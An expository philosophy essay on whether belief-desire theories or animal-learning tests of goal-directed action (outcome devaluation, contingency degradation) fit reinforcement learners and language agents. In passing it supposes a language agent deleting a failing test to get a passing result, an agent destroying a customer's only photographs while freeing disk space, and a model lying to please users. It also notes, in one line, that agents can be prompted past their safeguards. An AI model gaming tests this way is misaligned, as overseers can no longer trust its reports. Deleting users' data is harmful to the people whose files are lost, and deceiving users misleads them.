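# Belief-desire and animal accounts of goal-directed action as models for artificial agents

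## What the two accounts explain and what a learned agent is

People and other animals often act to bring about a result. Philosophers usually explain such behaviour in people by what the person believes and wants. Psychologists who study animal learning explain it by what the animal has learned about the results of its actions and how much it currently values those results. Both explanations are now candidates for computer systems whose behaviour comes from machine learning, since these also seem to act for results. It is an open question whether either explanation fits these systems and, if so, which fits better.

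The belief-desire account holds that an intentional action is one that the agent's beliefs and desires cause and make reasonable. Suppose a woman walks from her desk to the kitchen because she wants coffee and believes there is some there. Her desire and belief together cause her to go; if she had thought the jar was empty, she would have stayed at her desk or gone to the shop. They also make walking to the kitchen a sensible thing to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* traces the idea to Aristotle's practical syllogism, in which one premise gives the goal and another gives the way to reach it. Donald Davidson gave the account its modern causal form in 1963.

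A rat in a box presses a lever, a food pellet drops, and the rat eats it. On the animal account, the rat presses *for* the pellet if it has learned that pressing brings pellets and presses because it currently values them. It need not be able to give a reason. An experimenter can test the claim by making the pellets worthless to the rat, or by delivering them whether or not it presses. If the rat was pressing for the pellet, it should press less in either case. A rat that keeps pressing when it no longer wants the food has a habit, which is a learned response that a situation triggers. Without such changes, a habit and a goal-directed action can look exactly alike.

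The two accounts began with different subjects, neither of them software, although they can look like one explanation in two vocabularies. A rat's knowledge of the lever can be called a belief, and the value it places on the pellet a desire. People already talk about animals this way. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, a squirrel digs in the yard because it thinks there are nuts there. But the belief-desire account grew up around adults who can say why they acted. Aristotle held that animals can move voluntarily, but he reserved action proper for mature human beings, who can deliberate. Pacherie (2026) observes in *Agency* that philosophers have tended to take human intentional action as their paradigm, which makes it difficult to give a positive account of anything simpler. Animal researchers study subjects that cannot report anything, so they needed a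 test that could stand in for the question "why did you do that?"

### Agency, goals, and beliefs with desires

Someone who asks whether an AI system "really wants" something may be asking whether it is an agent, whether it has goals, or whether it has beliefs and desires. People often treat these as one question, but the answers can differ.

Agency is the capacity to act. In the loosest sense a fire acts on a log, but most writers want a narrower sense that includes ants building a nest and excludes the fire. They disagree about how much narrower it should be. Barandiaran and colleagues, whose 2009 proposal the entry on agency describes, require a unified thing, distinguishable from its surroundings, that does something by itself in accord with a goal or norm. Bacteria meet these conditions because they regulate their exchanges with their surroundings and keep themselves going. On this view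 their goal is to go on existing, although they represent no goals and have no beliefs or desires. The proposal also requires a metabolism, so it excludes artificial systems, however intelligent they are.

Goals differ from functions. A heart has the function of pumping blood and can do it well or badly, but nobody thinks it has circulation as a goal. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, treats functions and goals as two different ways in which a thing can be subject to standards of success. A glacier is subject to neither, because it can't interact with its valley correctly or incorrectly. For Butlin, a system has a goal only if it has a particular kind of history of learning or selection, and anything that has a goal is thereby an agent. He therefore addresses whether a system is an agent and whether it has goals together, without first settling whether it has beliefs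 or desires.

Most philosophers take a desire to be more than something that drives behaviour. It is a desire for something in particular, and it can combine with a belief in an inference about what to do. The philosopher Kim Sterelny has argued that an explanation in terms of desires can sometimes be replaced by an equally good one in terms of drives, which need not represent anything. Hunger, for example, might simply make an animal more active near food. Philosophers also disagree about what it takes to have beliefs and desires. Interpretivists hold that a system has them if attributing them explains and predicts its behaviour well, and on that view nothing obvious prevents a machine from having them. Realists also require the right internal states, so for them it is far from clear whether a machine can have beliefs and desires.

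The standard belief-desire account ties these questions together: to be an agent is to have states such as beliefs and desires that cause one's behaviour in the right way. Its defenders can soften this by offering it as a theory of one central kind of agency among several. The animal account bears most directly on goals. Someone can hold that a rat presses a lever to get a food pellet without deciding whether the rat believes anything.

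### How a machine learns what to do

A learned agent is an artificial system that acquires its way of choosing actions through training, not from rules a programmer wrote. Most current examples contain a neural network, a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights in response to feedback, and kinds of training differ in the feedback they use.

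In supervised learning, the feedback is the correct output. The training data are pairs of an input x and the correct output y, which an unknown function f assigns to x, and the task is to find a function h that approximates f. AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that helped start the present era of the field, learned in this way to sort images into 1,000 categories. For each image, it assigned a probability to every category. The training procedure compared these probabilities with the correct label and changed the weights slightly so that the correct category would score higher next time. The output has no influence on which image comes next.

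Reinforcement learning lacks both features. In *Reinforcement learning*, an introduction for philosophers, Haas describes the field's question as how an agent can improve its behaviour by learning from interactions with its environment, and gives the example of a baby plover that learns to survive by hopping around. In the formal version, the system receives a *state*, which describes its situation, and produces an *action*. It then receives a *reward*, which is a number that may be positive, negative or zero, and the next state, which depends on the action. A *policy* is a rule that maps states to actions, and the best policy yields the most total reward over time, on average. Nobody tells the system which action is correct, so it has to find out which actions lead to reward, including those that bring none now but make a large reward reachable later.

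DQN, which Mnih and colleagues described in 2015, learned to play Atari video games in this way. Its states were the pixels on the screen, its actions were the moves of a joystick, and its reward was the change in the score. For each action a in each state s it estimated a quantity Q(s, a), the total reward that it could expect after taking that action there. After every move the training procedure shifted the estimate in the direction of an error:

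R + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, a′ is the action with the highest estimate in that state, and γ is a number that makes later rewards count somewhat less.

A simple example shows how the formula works. A game begins in a room with two doors. The left door gives 1 point and ends the game. The right door gives no points and leads to a second room, where a switch gives 10 points and ends the game. All estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9, and each update moves an estimate by half of the error. On the first trip through the right door, the error for that door is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, so its estimate stays at 0. The estimate for the switch rises from 0 to 5. On the second trip, the error for the right door is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so its estimate rises to 2.25. The left door's estimate can never exceed 1, so the right door already has the higher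 estimate because it leads to the 10 points, even though it gives none itself.

The system stores a number for the right door and acts on that number, without ever predicting that the door leads to a room with a switch. Researchers call this model-free control, which means choosing actions by their stored values without predicting their outcomes. Under model-based control, a system predicts each action's outcome and values that outcome. The R-Max algorithm does this with two tables that it fills in from experience. One records which state tends to follow each action, and the other records how much reward to expect in each state. Before acting, R-Max works through the possible sequences of actions for a fixed number of steps and takes the first step of the most rewarding sequence. A trained DQN and a trained R-Max would walk through the same door in the two-room example.

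Reinforcement learning textbooks call the learning system "the agent", but the label doesn't establish that the system is one. Similarly, "reward" refers to a number that drives an update, and the term doesn't establish that the system wants that number or anything else. Butlin argues that the label "agent" is deserved because reinforcement learning, unlike the training of AlexNet, is sensitive to instrumental value, the value an output has because it leads to good results later.

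### Language models and language agents

A language model's training begins with something very like supervised learning. The training procedure gives the model a stretch of text, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next words, and the procedure adjusts the weights to make the actual next word more probable. No person has to label anything, because the text already contains the next word. GPT-3, released in 2020, learned this way from a very large body of writing. The model's outputs don't affect its later inputs during this phase, but they do when it is used to write a paragraph, because each word it produces is added to the text it receives as its next input.

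Developers then usually train the model further by reward. InstructGPT, an early example, was made by training GPT-3 with reinforcement learning, where the reward reflected how well human users judged its responses. One can treat the text so far as the state, the next word as the action, and the score of the finished response as the reward. The score can also come from a computer that checks answers automatically, as in coding and mathematics, where reinforcement learning has driven gains, as Newsroom America noted in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Because present-day language models are trained by both next-word prediction and reward, an argument about the agency of a pure next-word predictor may not apply to them.

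A language agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, memory or instructions, so that its outputs affect its later inputs. Suppose a user asks one to find out why a website keeps crashing. An ordinary hand-written program passes the request to the model, along with a list of commands it may use. The model outputs a command to open a log file. The program carries out the command and adds the file's contents to the text. The model receives the longer text and outputs another command, perhaps to change a line of code and restart the site. The loop continues until the model outputs a message that the work is finished.

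Opinions differ sharply on what kind of agent such a loop produces. *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*, an essay by two philosophers, describes agents of this design as having beliefs and desires, and as using them to make and update plans. The agents' goals are written in plain language that a person can read. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position: Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, reply in effect that designers merely presume these agents can sustain coherent goals. In their view, the agents inherit the defects of the models inside them, which include fabricating statements and being susceptible to prompts that defeat their safeguards.

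The question has become practical because people can now give these systems long pieces of work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rates tasks by how long they take human testers. According to Newsroom America, METR's chart showed that the length of task leading models can complete was doubling every four months. In its November 2026 update, METR found that models were still weaker at tasks that call for judgement, and its staff did not consider any of the evaluations that models designed for them useful.

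A rat keeps learning while it presses a lever, whereas many artificial systems learn first and then operate with some of their parts frozen.

| System | What training changes | What stays fixed in use | What still varies in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier (AlexNet) | Weights | Weights | The image |
| Model-free game player (DQN) | Weights, which determine the value estimates | Weights, once engineers stop the training | The screen |
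| Model-based planner (R-Max) | Tables of expected states and rewards | The tables, if engineers freeze them | The current state, and the calculation made from it |
| Language model | Weights, by prediction and then by reward | Weights | The text so far |
| Language agent | Weights of the model inside it | Weights, and usually the surrounding program | Instructions, stored notes and tool results |

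On Butlin's view, a frozen system, one whose training has ended, still acts because its outputs result from a learning process that was sensitive to instrumental value. He prefers this test of where an output comes from to defining agency as the capacity to learn to act for results. By that definition, a system would stop being an agent when its training ended, which seems odd for a program that plays the game as well as it did the day before.

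Freezing also limits how a system can respond when a result loses its value. If someone changed the rules of an Atari game so that a certain target no longer scored, a frozen DQN would keep shooting at it, because its learned values don't change after training. A language agent's weights are also fixed, but its next output may change if its user tells it that she no longer needs the website repaired.

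## The case for explaining learned agents by beliefs and desires

When a user calls off a website repair and her language agent stops work, a familiar explanation is that the agent wanted to do what she asked and came to believe that she no longer wanted the repair. Whether this is literally true depends on what it means to explain an action by beliefs and desires. Philosophers usually start on that question with Donald Davidson's 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes".

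### Davidson's causal theory

Davidson held that a "primary reason" explains an intentional action. A primary reason consists of a desire, or some other favourable attitude, towards actions of a certain kind and a belief that the action is of that kind. The attitude may be anything from an urge to a sense of duty. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Larry goes to a barber because he wants a haircut and believes he can get one there.

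The primary reason causes the trip and, at least in Larry's eyes, justifies it. The causal claim was the controversial one, because many of Davidson's contemporaries were sure that reasons could not be causes. *Reasons, actions, and the will* gives Davidson most of the credit for changing that view. A. I. Melden, for instance, argued that a cause must be logically independent of its effect, but that nobody can intentionally signal a turn without wanting or intending to. Davidson replied that the logical connection is between descriptions of the events, not between the events themselves. For example, a burn counts as a sunburn only if the sun caused it, but the sun still causes sunburns.

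Davidson's main argument that reasons cause actions starts from the observation that people often have more reasons than they act on. Larry might want both a haircut and a bottle of cream soda, and believe that he can get either from Gus. Each desire would justify the trip equally well. If he went for the haircut, something must make this true, and Davidson's answer is that the desire for a haircut caused him to go and the desire for soda did not. Philosophers who reject causal theories must explain the difference in another way. Some appeal to what the person would have done in other circumstances. On this view, Mary ate the asparagus for her health if she would have eaten it even without the good taste, but not if it had been unhealthy.

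Anyone who explains a machine's behaviour constantly meets Larry's problem, because several goals usually fit what the machine has done. Suppose a language agent deletes a test that its code keeps failing. The deletion would make sense if the agent wanted to tidy the code, or if it wanted a passing result. On Davidson's theory, only a goal that helped cause the deletion explains it.

Davidson also held that an action is intentional only under a description. Suppose a man flips a switch, turns on the light and unknowingly alerts a burglar outside. These are three descriptions of one hand movement. He did the first two things intentionally, but not the third. Alerting the burglar is still something he did, because the same movement was intentional under another description. Likewise, a language agent that deletes old files to free disk space may also destroy a customer's only copy of her photographs.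 If the belief-desire account fits the agent, its goal explains the deletion as a way to free space, and we could not infer from the loss that it had a goal of destroying photographs.

### When a desire has the right effect by accident

Davidson himself described a problem case for causal theories. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his hands loosen. His desire and belief caused the movement they gave him reason to make, yet he did not let go intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. The deviation can also occur later, between the movement and its result. In another of Davidson's examples, a man shoots at an enemy and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death.

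The usual reply is that the desire and belief must cause the action in the right way, and philosophers have proposed several accounts of what that way is. Some require the movement to be sensitive to facts that bear on the goal. A climber who let go on purpose would release his grip differently if the rope were sticky, and he would try something else if he noticed that a safety latch fastened the rope to his hips. The nervous climber's hands would loosen the same way in either case. Harry Frankfurt thought that what matters is whether the agent guides the movement while it is happening, which no list of earlier causes can capture. For cases like the pigs, philosophers commonly require that the result come about roughly as the person planned. Davidson doubted that anyone could fully state the conditions for causing an action in the right way.

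Software can have deviant chains too. Suppose a language agent's instructions include the sentence "The owner wants the crashes to stop", and the word "stop" happens to make the model more likely to output the command that stops the server. The server shuts down and the crashes end. The sentence caused the output, and the output brought about what the owner wanted, but only through an accident of wording. An engineer could expose the accident by rephrasing the sentence or changing the fault so that it called for a different command.

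Beliefs and desires may also not be enough to explain action. Michael Bratman argued in 1987 that intentions are a further kind of state, because a desire neither settles what a person will do nor controls her conduct. Someone can want clean teeth, believe that she must see a dentist to get them, and still stay at home for a year. She sets off only when she intends to go. She may also want to spend that morning at the beach, but once she has decided on the dentist, she can stop deliberating and plan the rest of the day around the visit. Many causal theorists therefore hold that the desire and belief cause an intention, which then causes the movement. Davidson later accepted that intentions cannot be reduced to beliefs or desires.

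### The argument from generative agents

None of this requires neurons or flesh, so a machine could in principle have beliefs and desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, argue that some machines probably do. Their larger question is whether things can go well or badly for an AI system, which on many views depends on whether it has desires. They work out what each of the leading theories of belief and desire implies about language agents, without defending any one theory, so a reader who is unsure which is right can still draw a conclusion.

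Proponents' main example is a set of simulated people, called generative agents, that Park and colleagues built in 2023. The agents live in a virtual town, Smallville, where they receive written descriptions of their surroundings and act by producing descriptions of what they do. Each begins with a short text that gives its occupation, relationships and goals. The program adds each agent's observations to a "memory stream", a file of English sentences. Because the file soon grows long, a language model (a version of GPT-3.5) scores the memories for importance and picks out the relevant ones. The model then draws general conclusions from them, such as what the agent values, and writes a plan for the day, which it can revise if something unexpected happens. The program adds the conclusions and the plan to the file too. The plan serves some of the functions that Bratman assigns to intentions.

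One agent's opening text included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited other residents, asked what they would like to do there, and used their answers to plan the party.

Representationalists hold that to believe or desire something is to have an internal state that represents it and has the right effects. In Jerry Fodor's version, the best known, these states must have contents that the world can match or fail to match, must cause behaviour, and must largely fit the generalisations of everyday psychology, such as that people tend to do what they think will get them what they want. Generative agents seem to fit this account closely. Their memories are English sentences that affect their plans, and a person who reads an agent's file can infer what the agent will do. Fodor believed that human thinking takes place in an inner language, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini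 point out that the agents' inner language is English.

Dispositional theories define beliefs and desires by what a system would do in various circumstances. In Robert Stalnaker's version, an agent desires something if it is disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring that thing about if its beliefs were true, and it believes something if it is disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy its desires if that thing were true. Because each is defined in terms of the other, an observer has to fit beliefs and desires to the whole pattern of behaviour at once. The party planner's behaviour fits this kind of explanation well, since inviting people and collecting their suggestions were sensible ways to bring about a good party, given what it had recorded about the town. The agents' goals also influence which new observations they attend to, and some philosophers hold that directing attention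 is one of the things desires do.

Stalnaker's definition is broad, however. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that on such a theory even a simple reinforcement learning system could have beliefs, if it responded to changes in its environment in ways that promoted its goals. DQN might then qualify, although it never predicts where its moves will lead. A theory that attributes beliefs and desires to both DQN and the party planner may be true, but we cannot use it to determine whether the two act for results in the same way.

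Other dispositional theories are stricter. For Eric Schwitzgebel, belief includes dispositions to have conscious experiences, so a system that behaved exactly like a believer but felt nothing would be a borderline case. On the hedonic theory of desire, to want something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to have come about, so a system that could not be conscious would apparently want nothing. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini answer that most theories have no such requirement. They add that if advanced aliens made contact, we could know they had beliefs and desires while still unsure whether they were conscious. This is plausible, but it concerns our evidence, and we might know that the aliens had beliefs before we knew they were conscious even if belief required consciousness.

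Interpretivism makes it easier to attribute beliefs and desires to machines. Davidson and Daniel Dennett both held versions of it, though Davidson also thought that only creatures with language can have thoughts. Without attributing the goal of a party to anyone in Smallville, an observer could list the conversations there but could not explain how they were connected or why a party gradually took shape. The standard worry is that someone could also interpret a thermometer as having beliefs. Dennett answers that the interpretation has to explain the thing better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would.

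Whether generative agents pass this test is less obvious than it first seems. A programmer can explain the party without mentioning desires, by saying that somebody typed a sentence about a party into a file and the program included that sentence when it prompted the model for a plan. This explanation is short and correct, but it gives no reason to expect the agent to ask its neighbours which activities they would enjoy. To predict that, the programmer has to use beliefs and desires, by adding that the model tends to write the plan that a person who wanted a good party would make.

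Functionalists identify a mental state by the role it plays in a larger system, so whether a language agent has beliefs and desires depends on how they specify that role. David Lewis proposed collecting the platitudes of everyday psychology and finding whichever states make them true. Language agents fit this account well, since their designers meant the sentences they store to work as the platitudes describe. Hilary Putnam's early version, which identifies mental states with the states of an abstract computing machine, also allows language agents to have them. Psychofunctionalists take the role from the scientific theory of human cognition, and a language agent may differ too much from a human to have any state that plays it. Critics call this view chauvinistic because it ties having a mind so closely to how human minds happen to work.

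Most of the theories favour attributing beliefs and desires to language agents, and the ones that don't are minority views. This supports the attribution, but the favourable theories are not independent of one another. Stalnaker, Dennett and Lewis all begin from the ordinary practice of explaining people by what they think and want. The designers of generative agents copied that practice when they wrote the program, so it is unsurprising that the agents meet these theories' criteria.

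### Representations inside a language model

A generative agent stores its memories in a file that anyone can open. A language model by itself has no such file, so any beliefs it has must be somewhere in its network. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look for them there, using five conditions that philosophers have placed on mental representation. Internal states should carry information about the world, cause behaviour, and support reasoning of a recognisable kind. Their structure should mirror the structure of what they represent. Finally, a selection process should have produced them, as evolution produced the states with which a toad detects flies; on this view, training counts as such a process.

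The central example for supporters of belief-desire explanations is Othello-GPT, which Li and colleagues described in 2023. The researchers trained a language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3", without giving it any description of the rules or the board. It learned to produce legal moves. They then trained a second program, called a probe, to predict from the activity inside the network whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank, and it was wrong 1.7% of the time.

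The probe's success does not show that the network represents the board, because a powerful enough probe could recover the list of moves from the network's activity and compute the board from it. The researchers therefore altered the activity as though a square had changed colour, and the network's predicted moves changed to suit the new board. Evidently the network had been using a representation of the board to choose its moves. It also did equally well in games that began with an opening move the researchers had left out of its training.

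Later findings are mixed. Lin and colleagues argued in 2024 that Othello-GPT chooses moves using thousands of narrow rules instead of a few general principles. Goldstein and Levinstein concede that this may make its behaviour look less psychological. But Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, did at least a small amount of planning when it composed verse. Researchers who traced its computations found that it activated possible rhyming words before it wrote the line leading up to them.

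Having beliefs and desires takes more than representing the world, since a street map represents a city but has no beliefs about it. Goldstein and Levinstein hold that a system also needs robust dispositions to act, but they leave open whether language models have them. Agents that write software break a large objective into smaller ones, run tests and change the plan when something fails. This behaviour is easy to describe in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. But a user supplies the agents' objectives, and each session typically starts with no memory of the last. Their behaviour also reflects several stages of training and several sets of instructions, with no clear order of priority among them.

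Defenders of belief-desire explanations worry most about instability. A small change in the wording of a question can change a language model's behaviour a good deal, which makes it hard to see the model as taking various means to one end. In *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, Ward (2025) notes that a system trained by reinforcement learning to play chess may pursue its goal coherently, but only in chess, whereas a language model can operate almost anywhere but may change its behaviour because of an irrelevant feature of the prompt. Ward would ascribe agency more readily to a system that adapted robustly across many environments and kept to coherent goals.

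One reply is that each conversation creates a different agent. The agent playing chess wants to win and has no interest in poetry, while the one in the next conversation wants to write a poem. Desires are then very short-lived, but Davidson's theory doesn't require them to last, and the reply works if behaviour is stable within each conversation. Another possibility is that a constant goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the varied outputs, and that the model sometimes outputs things it does not believe. This is much harder to test, because almost any output could be an attempt to please somebody, and once we allow that the model may be lying, its inconsistencies no longer count against its having beliefs. Evidence for such a goal would have to come from inside the network.

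Grace Helton has argued that a person believes something only if she can change her mind when given strong contrary evidence. This raises a separate doubt about whether a model with frozen weights can have beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that a frozen model can still adjust to what it reads during a conversation. If so, the network's temporary activity could amount to belief even though its weights could not.

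List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, is optimistic that experiments can help settle whether an artificial system has beliefs and desires. He treats the success of belief-desire explanations as evidence that a system really is an agent, much as the success of explanations that mention gravity is evidence that there is gravity. Such explanations are compatible with a description of the system's algorithms, because humans can also be described in terms of neurons, and no political scientist explains votes that way. On his view, a mental state causes an action only if the person would not have acted without it and would have acted with it in similar circumstances. Researchers can check both conditions on a machine. List also endorses Levinstein and Herrmann's view that whether AI systems have beliefs is "largely an empirical matter". Representing the world accurately helps a model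 predict text, so training might produce belief-like states as a by-product, and researchers can look for them.

Once we agree on what beliefs and desires are, whether a learned agent has them is mostly a question for experimenters. List, for example, defines a desire as a representation of a state to be achieved, or as a ranking of such states. But followers of Stalnaker and of Schwitzgebel, who understand belief differently, could agree about the result of every experiment on a generative agent and still disagree about whether it believes that there will be a party.

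### When a stored sentence is a desire

In a generative agent, the best candidate for a desire is a sentence in the memory stream of the form "You desire that P". The wording alone doesn't make it a desire, just as printing "We want happy customers" on a poster doesn't give the poster a desire. The sentence counts as a desire only if it does in the agent roughly what a desire does in a person.

A desire leads to different actions when it combines with different beliefs. If the party planner learns that the café will be closed that day, it should look for another room, and if it learns that someone else has already arranged everything, it should stop or offer to help. A stronger desire can also override a weaker one, and a desire stays the same when it is put in different words. An experimenter could test for all this by editing the file. She could delete the goal to see whether the invitations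 stop, replace the party with a chess tournament, reword the goal, or insert a false memory that the café has closed.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini rest much of their case on the Valentine's Day party, a single episode in which the behaviour fitted the goal. The program's design adds some support, because the goal sentence goes into the planning step and we can therefore trace its influence more directly than that of any human desire. This largely meets Davidson's causal requirement, but it does not rule out a deviant causal chain. We also cannot tell from one party how far the agent would have adjusted if things had gone differently.

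A state that dependably affects behaviour might still not be a desire. Warren Quinn imagined being in a state that disposed him to turn on any radio he saw that was off, but it is doubtful that he wants the radios on in any sense that matters to him. Chris Heathwood distinguishes a mere disposition to get something from genuine attraction to it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that a language agent could be genuinely attracted to an action if its disposition to perform it came from reasoning about how to achieve its basic goals. Rote habits would fail this test, so their belief-desire account draws a line close to the one that animal researchers draw between habit and goal-directed action. The suggestion works for actions that serve a further goal, but it does not explain what makes the basic goal itself a desire rather than a mere disposition.

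### Excluding puppets

A skilled puppeteer can make a marionette behave in arbitrarily complex ways, so an interpretivist needs some reason to deny that it has beliefs and desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose that a thing has no mental states of its own if the explanation of each thing it does involves someone else's mental states about that behaviour. The marionette's arm goes up because the puppeteer wants it to. The same condition excludes a novelist's characters, even if the novelist gives each one a full set of beliefs and desires and then works out, step by step, what they would do. It also excludes companies. If Microsoft sues Google, a lawyer has to file the papers, and she files them because of what she believes about Microsoft's action.

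The people who build and use language agents do not usually think about each thing the agents do. Whoever gave the party planner its goal need not have thought about which neighbour it would invite first, and to this extent the agent is not a puppet. But Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini do not apply their condition to the language model inside the agent. At each step the program gives the model a description of a character, and the model works out what that character would do, much as a novelist does. If the model has beliefs about the character, those beliefs help explain every action of the agent, and the agent is the model's puppet. Any evidence that language models have such beliefs, of the kind Goldstein and Levinstein look for, would then be evidence that the agents built from them are puppets.

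A natural reply is that the model is part of the agent. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compare it to the agent's cerebral cortex, and a person's own cortex does not make her a puppet. The comparison would be more convincing if each agent had its own model, but in Smallville the same model produces the thoughts of all the residents, as one novelist does for all her characters. A defender could answer that the model carries nothing over from one resident's turn to the next, so each run of it belongs to a single resident, or she could deny that the model has beliefs. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt that a language model on its own has stable enough desires to be an agent, but their condition concerns mental states of any kind, so beliefs would be enough to trigger it.

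The condition also has trouble with cases that involve no computers. A dancer has beliefs and desires even if she takes every step because a choreographer wanted exactly that step. Presumably she counts as having them because they help to explain what she does, but this reply assumes that she has them, which the condition was meant to determine. A marionette driven by clockwork would pass, since clockwork has no thoughts. The condition therefore excludes puppets that have a thinking operator but may also exclude some people, and interpretivists need another reason to exclude the clockwork marionette. It does mark one real difference in how people use language agents, since someone who dictates every command makes the agent a puppet, while someone who sets it a goal in the morning and comes back in the evening does not.

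## How experiments on animals separate goal-directed action from habit

A single party in Smallville was not enough to show how its planner would have acted in other circumstances. Researchers can change an animal's circumstances and observe how it acts, and they sometimes find that behaviour that looks purposeful is not.

### Chicks that chased their food away

A hungry chick that sees a food cup walks to it, perhaps because it has learned that walking towards food gets it there. Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, built a runway in which walking towards the cup could leave the chick further from it. Photocells tracked the chick's position, and a motor moved the cup in the same direction as the chick. For 20 of his 40 chicks, the cup moved twice as far as the chick did, so they had to walk away from the food to reach it. If a chick stood 30 cm from the cup and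 walked 10 cm towards it, the cup retreated 20 cm and the gap grew to 40 cm. If the chick walked 10 cm away, the cup followed by 20 cm and the gap shrank to 20 cm. For the other 20 chicks, the cup moved only half as far as the chick, so approaching it worked but took longer.

Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with a minute to reach the cup on each trial. For half of each group only the cup moved, while for the other half everything the chick could see moved with it. The control chicks succeeded on 99% of trials when the cup moved alone and 94% when everything moved. Chicks on the reversed runway succeeded on 35% and 22%. Some chicks ran after the cup so fast that they slipped and fell. On the last day Hershberger also gave them trials with the tracking switched off, and they reached the food at least 96% of the time, so they were hungry enough and walked well enough to reach it.

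If a chick stepped forward because doing so brought it closer to food, it should have stopped when stepping forward began to leave it farther away. Researchers such as Anthony Dickinson have therefore taken the result as evidence that a chick's approach to food is not goal-directed. The sight of food triggers the approach, and outside Hershberger's experiment, approaching food almost always gets the chick to it.

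Hershberger himself drew a different conclusion, following William Powers's theory that organisms act to bring their perceptions to an intended value. On this view, the chick intends to see the food loom larger, and its muscles automatically do whatever normally produces that sight. The chick therefore has something like a goal but cannot choose the movements that serve it. On either interpretation, it did not select its steps for their results.

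One chick did much better than the rest, succeeding on 54 of its last 60 trials even though its whole surroundings moved. It stood sideways with its head up, sidestepped until a piece of glitter tape above the cup was directly in front of it, and then lowered its head to eat. If it lowered its head too soon, it chased the cup away like the others. Hershberger thought the bird was repeating a fixed pattern of movements, which it could do only while ignoring the food. But it may have learned to sidestep because sidestepping led to food. We can't tell from the experiment which explanation is right, because Hershberger never made the food worthless to the bird to see whether it would stop. The chicks were only two weeks old at the end, and he acknowledged that they might have adapted with more time.

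### Making the outcome worthless

Outcome devaluation is the standard way to tell whether an action is goal-directed or habitual. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food. The rats also received a second kind of food regardless of what they did. The two foods came on separate days in the first experiment and alternated within each session in the second.

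The researchers then gave the rats an aversion to one of the foods by making them ill with lithium chloride injections after they ate it. The experimental group came to dislike the food it had earned by pressing the lever, while the control group came to dislike the free food. The rats did not press for food in this phase, so no rat had ever pressed the lever and received a food it disliked.

Finally, the rats could press the lever again, but it no longer produced food. The rats that disliked the earned food pressed less than those that disliked the free food. Both groups had been ill, so illness alone could not explain the difference. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

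The lever must deliver no food during the test. Suppose that one rat has learned only to press when it sees the lever. The pellets strengthened this response during training, but the rat stored nothing about what pressing produces. When it later develops an aversion to the pellets, it presses as before, because it has not learned that pressing produces them. A second rat has learned that pressing brings these pellets. When it later learns that the pellets are unpleasant, it can combine the two facts and press less, although it has never pressed the lever and received a pellet it disliked. If the lever still delivered pellets during the test, both rats would slow down because each press would be followed by something unpleasant, and the experimenter could not tell which rat had learned what pressing produces.

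All rats press less once food stops coming, whatever they have learned, so the evidence comes from comparing groups. Many later experiments make the comparison within each rat. *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* (Griffiths, Morris and Balleine, 2014) describes a design in which rats learned to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another. The experimenters then let the rats eat as much as they wanted of one food and offered them a choice between lever and chain, with no food from either. The rats preferred the action that had earned the other food. General tiredness or loss of appetite would have reduced both actions.

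### Making the outcome free

The second test changes the connection between the action and its outcome and leaves the outcome alone. Researchers measure that connection, the *contingency*, by comparing two probabilities. Liljeholm (2021), in *Agency and goal-directed choice*, gives the formula

ΔP = p(r | a) − p(r | not a)

where the first term is the probability of the reward r if the animal performs the action a, and the second is the probability of the reward if it does not.

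Suppose that a rat has a 10% chance of a pellet in any second in which it presses a lever, and no chance in any other second. The difference between these probabilities, ΔP, is 0.1. The experimenter then adds free pellets, so that seconds without a press also have a 10% chance, and ΔP falls to zero. Food still follows a press as often as before, so a mechanism that strengthened whatever the rat did just before food arrived would keep strengthening lever presses, even though pressing no longer makes food more likely.

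Balleine and Dickinson ran this test with rats that had learned both to press a lever and to pull a chain, one for sucrose and the other for pellets. They then gave one of the foods freely, so that it was equally likely whether or not the rat performed the action that had earned it. Griffiths and colleagues report that the rats reduced that action selectively. The other action is again the control, because any effect the free food might have by filling the rats up or keeping them busy eating should apply to both actions. Similarly, the more researchers degraded the contingency for healthy volunteers, the less often the volunteers performed the action and the less they judged it to be a cause of the outcome.

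One remaining alternative explanation is that a rat that has eaten a lot of free sucrose is tired of it, in which case the experimenter has accidentally devalued the outcome. Some rats responded to one kind of change but not the other, which is evidence against this explanation.

### The belief criterion and the desire criterion

In 1990 Cecilia Heyes and Dickinson used these tests to connect animal research with the belief-desire account. They proposed two criteria for treating an animal's behaviour as an intentional action. The *belief criterion* requires the behaviour to depend on the animal's knowledge that the behaviour causes the outcome. The *desire criterion* requires it to depend on whether the animal currently wants the outcome. Contingency degradation tests the belief criterion, and outcome devaluation tests the desire criterion. Hershberger's runway also tests the belief criterion,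 and most of his chicks failed.

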